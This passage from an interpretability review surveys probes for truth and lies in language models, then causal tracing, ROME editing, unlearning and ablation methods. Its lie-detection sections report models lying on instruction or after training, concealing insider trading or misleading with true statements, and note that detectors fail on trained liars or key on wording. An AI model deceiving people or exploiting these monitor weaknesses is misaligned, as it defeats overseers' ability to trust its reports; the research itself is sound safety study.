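To separate the most general directions from the most specific, the researchers used the same repeated erasure as Elazar and colleagues, first with probes trained on all the data. The first general direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on every dataset. They then trained probes on one type at a time, using what was left after the erasure. The resulting directions were accurate for their own type but near chance for others, which is good evidence that specific directions also exist.

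Steering gave different results from probing. Ying and colleagues added directions at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured whether the model favored correct answers to 1,024 factual questions over wrong ones. On average, steering along the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% (0.05 in log-probability), while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7% (0.07). These effects are small, and the test favored directions learned from facts. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds even more than the general one, so how well a direction matches the test may matter more than how specific it is. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering, which fits the earlier finding that models may not use information that a probe can read.

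Training a base model into a chat assistant may also make these directions less similar. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for factual truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. Two papers could therefore disagree about whether sycophancy shares a truth direction because one studied a base model and the other a chat model.

### When right angles mean little

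Several claims about separate truth directions rest on low ordinary cosines between them. Ying and colleagues instead used the covariance-weighted (or Mahalanobis) cosine, which gives more weight to axes along which activations vary more. For two probe directions *u* and *v*, it is

covariance-weighted cosine = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. It records how much the activations vary along each axis and how the axes vary together.

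Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose that the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then the weighted cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

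The first coordinate typically varies ten times as much as the second, and both probes give it the same positive weight, so they rank most examples in a similar order. The covariance-weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

The study's data resembled this example, with most of the variance in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. Across all pairs, the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

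The 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks because one probe in each pair was trained on the test domain and classified it almost perfectly. A high correlation with that probe's scores almost guarantees that the other probe is accurate too. The weighted cosine also can't predict how well a detector will do on a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of, because calculating it requires labeled data from the new domain to train the second probe.

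Ying and colleagues found near-zero cosines between probes with excellent transfer, so orthogonality by itself is weak evidence for separate representations. This caution applies to the 2025 argument by Azizian and colleagues that the geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks, to the cosines that Poulis and colleagues report for different instructions, and to those between refusal directions. Failed transfer is better evidence that probes differ in practice, because it doesn't depend on how researchers measure angles.

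### Falsity, belief and the intent to deceive

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model asserts but believes to be false. The paper takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when it isn't under pressure to lie. By this definition, a model that sincerely gets a fact wrong isn't lying.

A model can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false. A probe that detects only falsity would miss this kind of deception. Marks and Tegmark explicitly limited their study to the truth of factual statements, so these cases don't contradict their findings, but they are evidence against treating a truth probe as a general deception detector.

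Even when a model makes false statements on purpose, it can be hard to tell what a probe is detecting. Long and colleagues told models to judge statements honestly or deceptively. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Probes could predict the model's answer under every instruction, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Long and colleagues infer that the factual information remains and that later layers switch the answer.

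However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction. A model that always lies answers "False" exactly when a statement is true, so under the deceptive instruction, a probe for truth and a probe for the answer are the same except for the sign. High accuracy therefore can't show whether the model represents the truth or its answer. A better test would be to apply the probe from the honest condition to the deceptive one without retraining it. Its predictions should still match the facts if it detects truth, and reverse if it detects the planned answer.

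In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deceptive intent rather than falsity. They presented the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the completed statement was true. Their probes scored above 0.96 on tests such as detecting when a model conceals insider trading.

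In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices matter most. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, and the set of facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of the statements.

The 2.7% figure for layers mostly reflects which layers Natarajan and colleagues compared, so it conflicts less with Poulis and colleagues than it seems to. Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of a 42-layer model, all around the middle or later. Poulis and colleagues saw the reversal on negated statements in the first third of Llama. An analysis of variance can only measure the effect of the options researchers include, so the 2.7% doesn't show that the choice of layer is generally unimportant.

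The claim about intent is also stronger than the evidence. The training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether the model intended to comply. In one example, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation and then asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. It also flagged a lot of innocent fiction. Such a probe may detect situations that call for deception, whether or not the model deceives anyone.

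Natarajan and colleagues found no instruction pair that worked well for every kind of deception. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this choice relied on the test results. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. Datasets therefore do favor particular probes to some extent, but not consistently enough to justify choosing probes from the test results.

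### When the prompt or the wording gives the lie away

A deception probe can also transfer perfectly to new topics without detecting deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on lies and honest answers from one domain (geography, science or history), with 12 facts per domain. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on the two domains it hadn't seen. But in all three domains, the lies came from prompts with the same role-play template, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned this difference instead of deception.

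Nyoma then trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. When the model family also changed, the average score was 0.821. The drop from 1.00 can't be attributed entirely to the template, because Nyoma also changed how activations were represented so that models could be compared. Some signal carries over between formats, but both formats still instruct the model to say something false.

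When the prompts were matched in length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 persisted, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The cause of the drop is unclear because adding filler text altered Phi-3's activations unusually strongly. Adding the deception direction never produced a plausible false answer in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a deceptive run never restored the truth.

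More varied tests show how much the type of lie matters. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared seven kinds of probe at two depths of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models produced themselves.

| What the model lies about | 20% of the way through | 66% of the way through |
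|---|---|---|
| Itself, to win a game of persuasion | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two sets and worse for the third, so neither depth is best for detecting lies in general. More flexible probes helped only occasionally. At the deeper layer, training on omissions worked best for both sets of hazardous questions, while training on fabrications worked best for the persuasion game. Training on a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never best.

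This last result need not conflict with the success of joint training in Ying and colleagues' study. Their joint probe was trained on examples from every domain on which they tested it, while the mixture here came from a separate dataset. Joint training can find a direction that works for several known kinds of lie but not for a new one.

The scores of 0.13 and 0.14 are far below chance. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrication as the reverse of falsely denying dangerous knowledge. The wording of the answers may be a simpler explanation. Al Zami and colleagues report that in Llama 3.3 70B's version of this dataset, 125 of 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowing the answer, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that associated "I do not know" with honesty would therefore rank most of the lies as honest.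 The layer also matters. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 at layer 20, but a probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer separated lies from honest replies well.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They first tested directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest role-play characters. In Llama and Qwen, these directions were no better than random ones at distinguishing the lies from the honest replies.

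They then built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same scripted denial after each. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. It mainly indicates whether the model knows the answer, and a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so it isn't a complete lie detector. But knowing the answer is part of what makes a denial a lie, and the wording of the replies can't explain the result.

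### Why lie detection remains harder to settle

Researchers could settle the dispute over negation by running the same probes at every layer, because everyone agrees that "Paris is not in France" is false. The dispute over whether truth directions are general or specific is also partly settled. Probes can find both kinds in the same model, but it is unclear whether the model uses a general one.

Disputes about lie detectors are harder to resolve because the correct label depends on what the model believes. *Did you lie?*, an evaluation of lie detectors, found that most existing models trained to lie for research purposes don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The researchers trained 13 new models to lie, and the models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite. When models lied because a prompt told them to, detectors worked better on more capable models.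 When models had been trained to lie, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A high score on prompted lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe has located deception in general.

The difference between representational and causal localization also matters for deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that models tell on instruction with lies they tell unprompted. Like Nyoma, it reports that detection and control do not necessarily go together.

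## Factual recall, and the gap between finding a fact and editing it

The gap between detecting a behavior and controlling it is best documented for factual recall. In 2022, researchers traced recall to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers of GPT models, then changed individual facts by editing those layers. The success of the edits seemed to confirm the location. A year later, another team found that edits also worked in layers where tracing had not placed the fact. Causal and editable localization can therefore identify different layers, although the 2022 work had treated them as nearly the same thing.

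### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, so the model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about. She then repeats the noisy run with one activation, at one layer and token, set back to its value from a clean run. The score is the probability that this recovers:

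indirect effect of an activation = P(Seattle) with noise and that activation restored − P(Seattle) with noise alone

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

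The team then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They also restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then achieved little, so those layers seem to matter mainly because the middle MLPs process what they pass on. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not have this effect.

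Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the model's stored information about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the prompt. A follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and identified layers 3 to 8 as critical. These models are old, and newer families such as Llama and Qwen may not recall facts in the same place.

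### Editing as confirmation

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues designed to test this, treats the second matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. A vector *k* that represents the subject goes in, and a vector *v* that represents its properties comes out:

*v* ≈ *Wk*

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes *k* from the MLP's activations at the subject's last token. Next, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, it makes a small change to *W* so that *k* produces that vector, while disturbing other associations as little as possible.

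Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one for essentially all the original prompts and for 96.4% of rephrased ones. The edits rarely spread to related subjects, for which the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best around layer 18, near the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. The follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads each change over the critical layers and inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, with 96.7% accuracy on the edited prompts.

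ROME uses gradient descent to search for any layer output that produces "Paris", whether or not the layer ever helped to produce "Seattle", and this weakens the confirmation. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of them is little evidence of where the original fact was.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

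The match between tracing and editing was also based on averages across facts. Suppose edits work best at layer 6 for every fact, while tracing effects peak at layer 4 for half the facts and at layer 8 for the other half. If the peaks are broad enough, the average tracing effect will also be highest at layer 6, even though the tracing peak is at the wrong layer for every fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and calculated the share of the lost probability that came back. Then they used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers in turn and scored the result:

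rewrite score = (P(false answer) after the edit − P(false answer) before) / (1 − P(false answer) before)

Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there was close to zero in most layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, it was slightly negative, at −0.13. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, the correlation would be positive. The team also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained (R²).

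| What the prediction uses | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, then, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variance.

The 0.947 figure for layer choice is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. An edit at the subject's name can hardly work there, because no attention step remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Much of the 0.947 therefore probably reflects ROME's failure at that one layer. The high scores at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to predict.

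But this ceiling doesn't seem to explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits by their success on rephrased prompts or by their side effects on similar subjects. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. In other settings, though, restoring and removing activations can give different answers.

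### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Inserting a false fact differs from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four more tasks, some closer to what tracing does. Their example is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Prompt | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy |
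| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Across these combinations, layer choice alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. The likely reason is noise, since fact forcing is the only task that uses a noisy subject.

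That match has little practical value, since nobody needs a model that answers correctly when the subject is scrambled. It matters more that tracing was almost no help for erasure, because removing dangerous or private information is one of the main reasons to locate a fact.

These experiments refute the idea that engineers can use tracing to choose which layer to edit, but not the claim that information about the subject passes through the MLPs at its last token. Hase and colleagues say that tracing helped reveal the role of that position, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact, not where best to edit its weights.

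To explain why edits succeed in layers other than the ones where a fact was found, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer could then override what other layers contribute. They did not test this hypothesis. It is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, although the two papers cite earlier work to support opposite views on whether a transformer's layers are interchangeable.

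### Knowledge neurons

Before causal tracing, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had proposed a much more precise location. They gave BERT, in its 12-layer version, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron at the blank:

attribution = *w* × average slope of P(correct answer) as the neuron rises from 0 to *w*

Here *w* is the neuron's normal value, and the slope is how fast the probability changes with the neuron. A distance multiplied by an average slope gives the total change, so the score is equal to the probability lost by setting that neuron alone to zero. (Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.)

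For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected neurons with attribution scores at least a fifth as high as the top score, then kept only those shared by most prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%.

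The number of neurons was small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted how widely prompts had to share a neuron until the average number was between two and five. The suppression test also nearly repeats the selection rule, because both measure what happens when a neuron is set to zero. Other results are better evidence that the neurons are related to particular facts. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared only 0.09 neurons on average. The neurons were also more active on web sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact (0.485) than on sentences that mentioned only the subject (0.019).

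Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, point out a contradiction between Dai and colleagues, who located facts in the top layers, and Meng and colleagues, who located them in the middle layers. But the two teams looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, so they couldn't have found anything at the subject's name. The teams also used different kinds of models and different measures of importance.

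Niu and colleagues mainly object that the same method also finds neurons for grammar. Using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Both were in the top layers, like the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely, but also "scattered", which can go with a singular noun. Since "scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

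The effects were also too weak to change many answers. Suppressing neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge.

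A model could have neurons for both grammar and facts. But the method is tuned to return a handful of neurons, and it does so for grammar too, so getting a handful is weak evidence of having found a fact. The low success rate of the edits is a stronger objection to the claim that these neurons control recall.

ROME changes answers far more reliably, but its edits are narrow. After Niu and colleagues used it to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL, the model still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After an edit made "lawyer" the model's answer for whom to see about a toothache, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that a ROME edit works in only one direction, so the reversed sentence needs its own edit. These failures show that ROME changes something narrower than a belief, but it could still be editing the right place if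 the model stores each direction and each wording separately.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found evidence of this dependence on wording. Dai and colleagues had assumed that different prompts for one fact share the same neurons, and had discarded neurons that weren't shared. The later study found many facts for which this assumption fails. It proposes that neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that the model selects among them dynamically. A knowledge-editing method based on this idea beat two baselines by 8% and 9% at erasing facts from Llama 3 8B. If the proposal is right, two teams that use different templates could find different neurons for the same fact without either making a mistake.

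### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

ROME and knowledge neurons follow a common pattern in interpretability, in which researchers find a candidate location, edit it, and treat a successful edit as evidence for the location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness. It started from inference-time intervention, an earlier method that trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. In Alpaca 7B, the method steers 16 of 1,024 heads.

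At first, the location seemed to matter. Wang and Veitch steered the 16 selected heads along their difference-in-means directions and did the same with 16 random sets of heads. Steering the selected heads produced clearly better answers, judged on truthfulness and informativeness together (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But the selection and the steering relied on the same activations. If a head barely separates true answers from false ones, its difference-in-means direction will be mostly noise, and steering along it will fail even if a better edit to that head would work. So Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location by training small edits to make the model favor true answers over false ones. Each edit could write only through the chosen heads.

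With optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the heads, but random sets of 16 often did just as well, so the result is not strong evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the full result, although none of the five had high probe accuracy.

Their edits were somewhat less local than "single head" suggests. Each edit wrote to only one head, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit to an uninformative head could therefore draw on information from its neighbors. Location still mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short and the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

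The study covers one behavior in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to prove that a successful edit doesn't by itself show where a behavior is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* notes that an edit is evidence of localization in the tautological sense that the behavior can be changed from that place. A stronger claim requires a comparison with equally well-optimized edits elsewhere. ROME has the same weakness because it also optimizes its edit for whichever layer the researcher chooses.

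### Unlearning and the source of a fact

So far, success has meant that the model's answer changes. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues by asking whether the change lasts and carries over to other kinds of question. They argue that methods such as causal tracing, which score components by their effect on the output, tend to find the parts that extract a fact and format the answer. Editing those parts may hide the fact while leaving it in the model, so they preferred to edit the MLPs that look up the fact.

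Their main experiments used facts about which sport an athlete plays, in two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model, and also an equal number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing or at random.

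On multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits still worked well, beating the other methods by more than 40%. The team also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among the three possible sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 63% suggests that much of the original knowledge had survived.

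Results from probes were similar. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers, but they were much less accurate after lookup edits. This is the least independent of the results, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

Lookup edits did not always have an advantage. For example, most methods did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball player. On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice and rephrased questions, but relearning was so hard after every method that it didn't distinguish between the methods.

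Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues. Both groups found causal tracing to be a poor guide to editing, and Guo and colleagues found that methods like it often did no better than updating the whole model. Their new finding is that a different kind of localization can help when the goal is to remove a fact rather than change one answer. But they chose one set of layers for all the athletes, so they didn't test whether localization can guide edits to individual facts.

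### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, is less encouraging. It tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning is a good guide to which components to train. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a target task while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. They compared training everything, training only the 800 components of the task's circuit, and training 800 random components with the same balance of attention and MLPs.

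On arithmetic, training only the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training randomly chosen components. The benefit seems to come from training fewer parameters, regardless of which ones. Without the comparison to random components, the experiment would have looked like a success for interpretability.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to circuits moving during training. When they trained all the components, the circuits shifted substantially, even for a task on which the model already had over 85% accuracy. A circuit found beforehand may therefore leave out components that the model later needs for the task, and freezing them holds the model back. To check this, they fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, and used that circuit to guide a new run from the start. This worked much better, but it is impractical because the full fine-tuning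 has to be done first.

Attention components moved more than MLPs, so the researchers predicted that localization would help more with facts, which they associate with MLPs, than with skills that rely on attention. They tested this by making models unlearn either hazardous biology (from the WMDP benchmark) or induction, the copying of repeated patterns. In the table, forgetting is one minus accuracy on the material to be unlearned.

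| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit outperformed random components by more for biology (0.020 in forgetting and 0.016 in general accuracy) than for induction (0.003 and 0.008). This fits the prediction, but the differences are small and each kind has only one task. Chen and colleagues call the success of localization on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness". That seems too strong, because if circuits for facts stay in place, localization would help with facts but not extend to skills. The result also depends on how large they made the circuit, since larger circuits did outperform random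 selections of the same size.

Chen and colleagues found their circuits by measuring effects on the output, the kind of localization that Guo and colleagues had also found unhelpful. They didn't retrain their models to see whether the biology knowledge returned, so they could have missed a lasting advantage like the one Guo and colleagues reported.

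## Ablation and patching choices that change the answer

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion about facts whether they restored activations or zeroed them. Other studies have found that changing the method in this way, within a single network, identifies different components. "Intervening on a component" can refer to many different experiments, and Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that the details vary greatly between papers and that researchers have no consensus on best practice.

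### Zeros, averages and other inputs

Suppose a head's output indicates to later layers whether a sentence's subject is plural. The output is 5.5 for plural subjects and 4.5 for singular ones (these numbers are invented). Here is how zero, mean and resample ablation (which substitutes the head's output on another input) affect it when the subject is plural.

| Type of ablation | New value | Change |
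|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.5 |
| Mean | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Resample, from a singular sentence | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Resample, from another plural sentence | 5.5 | 0 |

Zero ablation mostly removes the constant 5, which has nothing to do with grammatical number. If later layers rely on that constant, removing it could damage the output on every sentence, and the head would look important for reasons unrelated to plurals. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the information about number. Resample ablation replaces that information with information from another input. The result depends on which input the researcher draws, so she needs to average over several.

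Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers activations from other inputs, on the grounds that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that can occur. The head in the example, for instance, never writes 5.0. But the choice doesn't always matter. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with zeros and averages when they removed induction heads and function vector heads.

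### Noise or a matched prompt

Restoration studies corrupt a prompt's subject either with noise, as in causal tracing, or by swapping it for a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLPs at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, as in the original tracing work, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the more concentrated result.

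Part of this gap may be legitimate. Noise destroys all the model's information about the subject, while a swap preserves whatever the two subjects share, such as being a landmark in a European city. Restoring an MLP after noise can therefore bring back more information.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the network itself. They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where it has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In the circuit Wang and colleagues mapped for this task in 2022, duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" is repeated, S-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", restored one head at a time, and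 counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results with probability as the measure.

| Type of head (number in the known circuit) | Found after swapping the name | Found after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover (3) | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token (2) | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover (2) | 1 | 2 |
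| Induction (2) | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the name and adding noise each identified six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differed. On normal prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the name kept this pattern but reversed the two names' roles. With noise, they split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully repaired the output after a swap but only about half repaired it after noise, which suggests that noise had also damaged something else. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend matched prompts where possible.

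The choice of word to corrupt mattered at least as much. With the first "John" and "Mary" corrupted instead, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers.

### Removing and restoring

In Heimersheim and Nanda's thought experiment, two components are either both necessary or backups for each other. Let *f*(*A*, *B*) be the model's performance, where *A* and *B* are each 1 if the corresponding component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value.

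effect of restoring *A* = *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0)

effect of removing *A* = *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1)

| How the components combine | Restoring *A* | Removing *A* |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both (AND) | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing *A* and restoring *A* have effects of equal size only when *A* contributes the same amount whatever the state of *B*. A removal study and a restoration study of the same behavior can therefore identify different components and both be correct. Removing both components at once would reveal an OR, where either component alone is enough, but even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a backup may involve more than two heads.

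Real networks show both patterns. In indirect object identification, backup heads take over when researchers remove a name mover head, so the heads act much like an OR. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something closer to an AND in *Weight Patching*, which studies how instruction tuning teaches Llama 3.2 3B to follow formatting rules, such as writing only in capitals. Removing a few heads from the tuned model sharply reduced its compliance, but restoring the same heads in the untuned base model recovered little of it. They infer that these heads pass on a signal that other components must create first.

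Early tracing studies often restored a window of several adjacent MLP layers together. If layers contributed independently, a window's effect would equal the sum of its layers' separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum. When they restored single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. A window's effect comes from all its layers together, so attributing it to the middle layer overstates how precisely the method locates the fact.

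Restoring a component also restores what earlier components contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the second word and a neuron that recognizes the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the correct answer, because its saved activation already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone has no effect if "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoration therefore tends to favor late components in a chain, while removal can identify every component in it.

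### Self-repair

Removing a component can also mismeasure its importance, because the rest of the network can react to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they resample the layer's output and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

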